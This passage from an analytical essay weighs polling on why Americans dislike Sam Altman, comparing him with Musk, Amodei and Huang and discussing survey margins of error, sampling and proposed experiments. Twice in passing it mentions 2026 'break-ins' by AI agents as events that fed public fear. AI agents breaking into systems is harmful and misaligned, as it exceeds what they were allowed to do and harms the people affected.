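The companies would hardly have done better by keeping quiet about the dangers, however. In 1954 the head of America's Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and the nuclear industry spent the next two decades promoting its benefits and playing down its dangers. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, many people concluded that the industry had misled them, although the accident released little radiation. Altman can at least say that he warned the public. If AI companies had talked only about cures and tutors, the break-ins of 2026 would have looked like evidence that they had hidden the risks.

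The industry's warnings also can't have frightened the public on their own. Musk and Altman were warning of catastrophe by 2015, but hardly anybody outside the field was upset. Broad public alarm came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and people could see for themselves what AI could do. The warnings probably mattered because ChatGPT made them believable.

### How this fits the "bad guy" answer

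Altman's August explanation was about AI and his answer to Shamani was about himself, so both can be true. The first may help explain the second. A man who says his company's work could transform or end civilization is claiming enormous power over everyone else, and people who believe him have good reason to be wary of him. If AI executives had spent ten years describing AI as a tool for writing emails, Americans would have had less reason to be skeptical of their power.

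The two explanations assign responsibility differently, though. In August Altman criticized AI builders, a group that includes him. In November he described a trait of Americans and left out his own decade of warnings. Mentioning them would have made his answer more accurate and more modest.

If the message is at fault, the industry can write a better one, but if people distrust whoever runs a powerful technology company, a better message from the same person will sound like spin. Altman used his preferred message with Politico six weeks after recommending it to Senra. He talked about agency, liberty and people's control over the future, and he attacked the idea of one lab handing out benefits from above, the same idea he mocked in his "dear peasants" joke. To DeSantis, he sounded like an oligarch deciding for everyone else. The hostile reactions fit the "bad guy" explanation, but one round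 of them cannot show what the wider public thought.

Neither frightening talk nor a powerful job explains why Altman in particular became the villain. Amodei's warnings have been at least as alarming, and he also runs a very powerful AI company. If those two things were enough to make an executive unpopular, Americans who know both men should dislike them about equally.

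## What surveys can show about the four explanations

The four explanations predict different things, so surveys can partly test them. If Americans distrust whoever runs a powerful technology company, they should dislike Altman about as much as Musk, Zuckerberg and others with similar jobs. If they dislike Altman because of his own conduct, people who know of him should like him less than they like his peers, and opinion of him should have fallen when damaging stories came out. If people blame him for what AI costs them, his critics should complain about bills and prices, and he should have more critics near new data centers. If the industry frightened the public, his critics should talk about danger and lost jobs, and they should dislike Amodei too.

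Several pollsters have asked Americans whether they like Altman, and many have asked about AI, but they usually report the results separately, so readers can't tell whether the same people dislike both.

Small differences between survey results can be due to chance. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is at most about 98 points divided by the square root of the number of people surveyed. That is about 4 points for 541 people, 3 for 1,000 and 2 for 2,000. The margin is slightly larger once pollsters weight their samples to match the population.

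The formula is little help if the sample isn't random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) used only surveys with random samples, and gave an example of how wrong other surveys can be. In a poll of an online panel that anyone could join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. Most polls that name Altman rely at least partly on people the pollster found online, so their real errors may be larger than their stated margins.

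### Altman and his peers

The most useful comparison comes from the polling firm Verasight, which asked 2,000 adults on April 21 to 23, 2026, how favorably or unfavorably they viewed several technology executives (margin of error ±2.3 points). It published the results for each executive separately, in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* and *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is*. (Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia.) As the titles suggest, the main difficulty is that many people have never heard of these men.

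| Executive | Favorable | Unfavorable | No opinion | Net, all adults | Net, adults with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 17.7% | 27.8% | 54.5% | −10.1 | −22.2 |
| Musk | 34.1% | 47.3% | 18.6% | −13.2 | −16.2 |
| Amodei | 12.5% | 13.3% | 74.2% | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Huang | 18.0% | 11.9% | 70.0% | +6.1 | +20.4 |

Of those surveyed, 17.7% viewed Altman favorably (6.3% very, 11.4% somewhat) and 27.8% viewed him unfavorably (16.6% very, 11.2% somewhat). His net favorability, the first percentage minus the second, was −10.1. The other three averaged −2.6, so he was 7.5 points below them.

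The last column counts only people with an opinion, leaving out those who had never heard of the man or were neither favorable nor unfavorable. Only 45.5% of adults had an opinion of Altman, so his score becomes −10.1 ÷ 0.455 = −22.2. The other three now average +0.4, and his gap from them triples to 22.6 points. He also drops below Musk, although their six-point difference could be chance.

More Americans had a very unfavorable view of Musk (34.9%) than had any unfavorable view of Altman. But people who have never heard of Altman can't compare him with his peers, so the last column is a better test of whether he is disliked more than they are, though it also leaves out people who know of him and feel neutral. Excluding only the people who were unfamiliar with each man gives −14.6 for Altman and −13.5 for Musk, practically a tie.

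These results count against the idea that power alone makes an executive unpopular. Huang runs the most valuable company in the world, and most Americans with an opinion of him view him favorably. Altman could reply that Nvidia mainly sells to other businesses, so ordinary people hardly notice its power. Amodei's results are harder for Altman to explain. Amodei also has a powerful job and a record of alarming warnings, yet Americans with an opinion of him were almost evenly split.

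The timing may have favored Amodei, though. Verasight ran its survey two weeks after the New Yorker article about Altman's honesty and a few months after Amodei had publicly refused the Pentagon. Also, the roughly one quarter of Americans who had a view of Amodei probably follow AI more closely than most. They may know things about him that the rest of the public doesn't, or they may like AI more.

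An older poll shows how much the answer depends on the comparison group. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) covered 541 registered voters on June 3 and 4, 2025, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. Altman's net favorability was −36, with 36% unsure. Zuckerberg was at −59, Jeff Bezos at −45, Google's Sundar Pichai at −38 and Apple's Tim Cook at −13. The other four averaged −39, so Altman was about 3 points better than average. Excluding unsure respondents, he was at −56 and the other four averaged −47, which made him 9 or 10 points worse.

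Nearly all of Altman's apparent advantage in that poll came from his being less well known, though Zuckerberg still rated lower, at −66. A Morning Consult survey of about 1,800 people (roughly ±2 points) found the same order. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, published the survey in January. In it, 30% of respondents viewed Altman unfavorably, 26% viewed him favorably, and 44% had no opinion, while 49% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably and 34% favorably.

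Young adults gave a different ranking in August 2026, when CNBC and Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that Altman came second of nine leaders, with 31% trusting him. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had 35%, Musk 30%, Zuckerberg 29% and Amodei 24%. The margin of error was about ±3 points, so Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg were effectively tied.

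Altman ranked second for trust, but *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 69% of respondents did not trust him. The remaining 31% did, so the survey seems to have had no "don't know" option. People who must say whether they trust a stranger with AI will sensibly say no, which hurts the lesser-known Amodei more than Altman. But obscurity can't explain the whole ranking, since Nadella came first and isn't widely known either.

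People also overstate what they know. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters, conducted March 13 to 20, that included a fictional company among the real ones to catch people who claim to recognize every name. Polls about executives could include a fictional executive for the same purpose. Without that check, some of the people rating Altman may be rating the word "OpenAI" beside his name.

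Together, the polls suggest that Altman is less popular than Amodei and Huang among people who have a view, about as unpopular as Musk, and more popular than Zuckerberg. These results are consistent with both his explanation and his critics', because Americans dislike several powerful technology leaders but rate some higher than others, with Altman near the bottom.

### Whether the distrust is American

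Altman was right that Americans are skeptical of technology leaders. In the November 2026 Pew survey that Ludwig reported, 33% of adults had confidence in them, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about.

Americans may not be unusual in holding the attitude that Altman attributed to them. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular.

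Judging by views of AI, Altman's Indian audience had more reason to believe him. In early 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, compared with fewer than a quarter of people in India and South Korea. Pew surveyed roughly 1,000 or more people in each country, so chance can't explain differences that large.

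Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. That trust could make powerful AI companies seem less threatening, because people expect the government to restrain them. But only about one in seven Indians had heard a lot about AI, so some of that trust may fade with experience.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines surveys from more than 30 countries, describes a similar divide. Majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from it. So the divide is roughly between rich Western countries and much of Asia, and the United States is on the same side as Europe.

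These international surveys are about AI, its regulation or the companies that make it, so they don't show how people elsewhere feel about Altman. Indians may be excited about AI and dislike the people who sell it, or like those people because they hardly know them. To find out, a pollster could ask people in the United States, India, Britain and Germany, on the same dates, whether they had heard of Altman, what they thought of him, and what they thought of a powerful technology executive from their own country. If Indians who know Altman liked him but distrusted powerful Indian technology executives, his explanation would need major revision.

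### The reasons people give

In favorability polls, people rated Altman but weren't asked why, so the best evidence about their reasons comes from surveys about AI and the companies that make it. Respondents to those surveys express all of the concerns behind the four explanations, often by large margins.

The evidence about power is strong, but the numbers vary widely with the question. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to tokenfeed's account of a survey of 51,993 people that Anthropic ran in November and December 2025. The margin of error is less than half a point. In Public Policy Polling's survey, 7% trusted big technology executives most to decide technology policy, compared with 24% for the federal government and 28% for the states. The other 41% were unsure. Both results are consistent with Pew's 33%, because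 people can think executives mean well and still not want them to make the rules.

Some of these surveys had sponsors with an interest in the result. YouGov conducted the one described in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) for the Little Tech Association, which represents small technology companies. It interviewed 1,275 people from July 6 to 13, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. The conclusion is believable, but it also suits the association's interests.

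There is less evidence about honesty, and none of it is specifically about Altman. When Public Policy Polling asked why technology chief executives had done things that appealed to the Trump administration, 70% of respondents said the executives were just trying to please Trump, and 17% said they really believed in what they were doing. The pollster first listed several unflattering examples, including a change in Zuckerberg's wardrobe, so the question practically invited suspicion.

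Job losses worry more people than any complaint about Altman could. In the Economist/YouGov poll of February 13 to 16, a majority of Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. YouGov (2026) also reported that majorities had little trust in AI and thought companies were investing too much in it. In May, a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults (margin of error about ±2 points) also found that a majority expected AI to take jobs. Younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this, but in CNBC's August poll, 45% of young adults thought AI would hurt their own careers and 10% thought it would help.

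Fear of AI itself is also widespread. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Roser reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. "Could potentially" includes remote possibilities and "somewhat concerned" includes mild worry, but 38% still chose the strongest answer. The industry's warnings may have caused that, but so may the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and a poll taken afterwards can't show how much each contributed.

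As for costs, Osmonbekov reported that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center near where they live. This doesn't show that data centers make people dislike AI, let alone Altman, because people can oppose having a facility nearby without disliking the service it provides.

People may reveal more when they speak in their own words than when they choose from a list of worries. YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to Americans about AI, and 32% brought up corporate responsibility, including companies' profit motives and lack of openness. Their comments averaged a gloomy 3.3 out of 10. More people mentioned distrust of the information that AI gives them. The interviews support Altman's explanation somewhat, since many people raised the companies' conduct without being led to it. But the results leave out people who refuse to talk to an AI, who presumably include some of its fiercest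 critics.

A correlation in a survey can fit more than one explanation. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 48% of rural Americans did not trust AI at all, about twice the share among urban Americans. The cost explanation could account for this gap, because developers often want rural land for data centers. But age, politics or less use of AI at work could also account for it. Rural Americans are older on average, and the same report found that 48% of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all. A proper test of the cost explanation would match people's ratings of Altman with planned data centers and recent electricity bills in their area, then compare people of the same age and party.

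Many Americans use AI regularly without trusting it much. In December 2025, YouGov found that 35% of adults used AI tools at least weekly but only 5% trusted AI a lot. On one page of YouGov's popularity ratings, ChatGPT led the AI tools with 46% and Altman had 11%, partly because far more people know the product than the man. But using ChatGPT doesn't mean endorsing whoever runs the company. ChatGPT's popularity may even add to the distrust, because it gives the company power that people can worry about.

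An experiment could separate the reasons better than another poll listing people's worries. A pollster could randomly divide several thousand people into five groups. One group would only rate Altman. Each of the other four would first read a different true statement, about how hard he is to remove, what former colleagues testified, how data centers affect electricity bills, or his old warnings about extinction. The results would show which statement can turn people against him most, but not why people already dislike him.

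A sixth group could test Altman's own explanation more directly by rating an invented chief executive of an equally powerful AI company. If this group rated the invented executive as poorly as similar people rated Altman, the job would explain most of the dislike. If Altman's ratings were much worse, something about him would have to explain the difference.

### Whether events moved opinion

The available polls do not reliably show how much Altman's reputation has changed, because three different firms ran them, surveying different kinds of people and asking different questions. His net favorability was −36 in June 2025, −4 in the results published in January 2026 and −10 that April. Public Policy Polling interviewed registered voters by landline and text message, and introduced Altman and the others as executives of big technology companies, which reminded people of a reason to dislike them.

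Offering a middle answer can also change the results. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 34% of 1,133 adult citizens viewed Musk favorably and 54% unfavorably, with "don't know" as the only other choice. In April, Verasight let people answer "neither" and found the same 34% favorable, but only 47% unfavorable. A simpler explanation than a change in opinion is that some people who mildly dislike Musk chose the middle answer when they could, which alone would improve his net favorability by several points. He may also have won over a few critics between the two surveys.

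Having one pollster repeat the same question would avoid these problems. YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* does this every quarter, asking between 1,125 and 1,547 adults whether they have heard of Altman and whether they like him. In one reading on *Sam Altman*, YouGov's page about him, 57% had heard of him, 16% liked him, 26% disliked him and 15% were neutral. In what appears to be an earlier reading, 46% had heard of him and 11% liked him. If that order is right, the share who liked him among those who had heard of him rose from about 24% to 28%, so becoming better known doesn't seem to have made him less popular.

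Even this tracker cannot isolate the effect of one event. With samples of that size, a change of three points or less between quarters in the share who dislike Altman could easily be due to chance. Several events can also fall in the same quarter. The New Yorker article, the attack on his house and most of the Musk trial fell within about six weeks of one another. His remark about accepting "some bad things" and the firing of the three safety researchers both came in October, followed at the end of the month by his complaint about memory in home computers. If his rating fell that quarter, nobody could tell which of these was responsible.

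The June 2025 poll at least shows that Altman's bad image came before all of these events, since he already had far more critics than admirers among those voters.

Opinion of AI as a whole is easier to track, and it has clearly worsened. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults on June 22 to 28, 2026 (margin of error about ±2 points), 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser calculated that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one now. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before worsening in 2026, especially among young adults. In Morning Consult's polling, the share of people who did not trust AI at all rose 9 points in about a year, to 36%.

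Altman's rating is similar to that of AI itself. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 26% felt positively about AI and 46% negatively. The poll surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 and had a margin of error of about ±3 points. Among those who took a side, AI's net score was −28, not far from Altman's −22 seven weeks later. The questions and samples differed, so the similarity could be a coincidence. But it may also mean that many people dislike Altman mainly because they dislike AI and he is the person they associate with it. That would also help explain why Amodei and Huang do better, since fewer people connect them with AI.

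Politics, which the four explanations barely cover, has also affected opinion. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Altman's alliance with Trump may have contributed, but the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X, so much of the shift probably concerns the industry's closeness to the administration rather than anything Altman did himself. Anthropic, which had fought with the administration, ranked 15th of 100 companies for reputation. Companies with smaller partisan gaps generally scored better, though Axios' figures can't show whether avoiding politics improved their reputations.

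To measure how a story affects public opinion of Altman, a pollster would need to question the same people shortly before and after it, and ask about Musk, Amodei and AI too. If all the ratings fell together, that would suggest the story hurt the whole industry, while a fall in Altman's alone would suggest it hurt him in particular. This is difficult with an unexpected magazine article, but lawyers and reporters knew the date of the Musk trial months in advance, so a pollster could have planned surveys around it.
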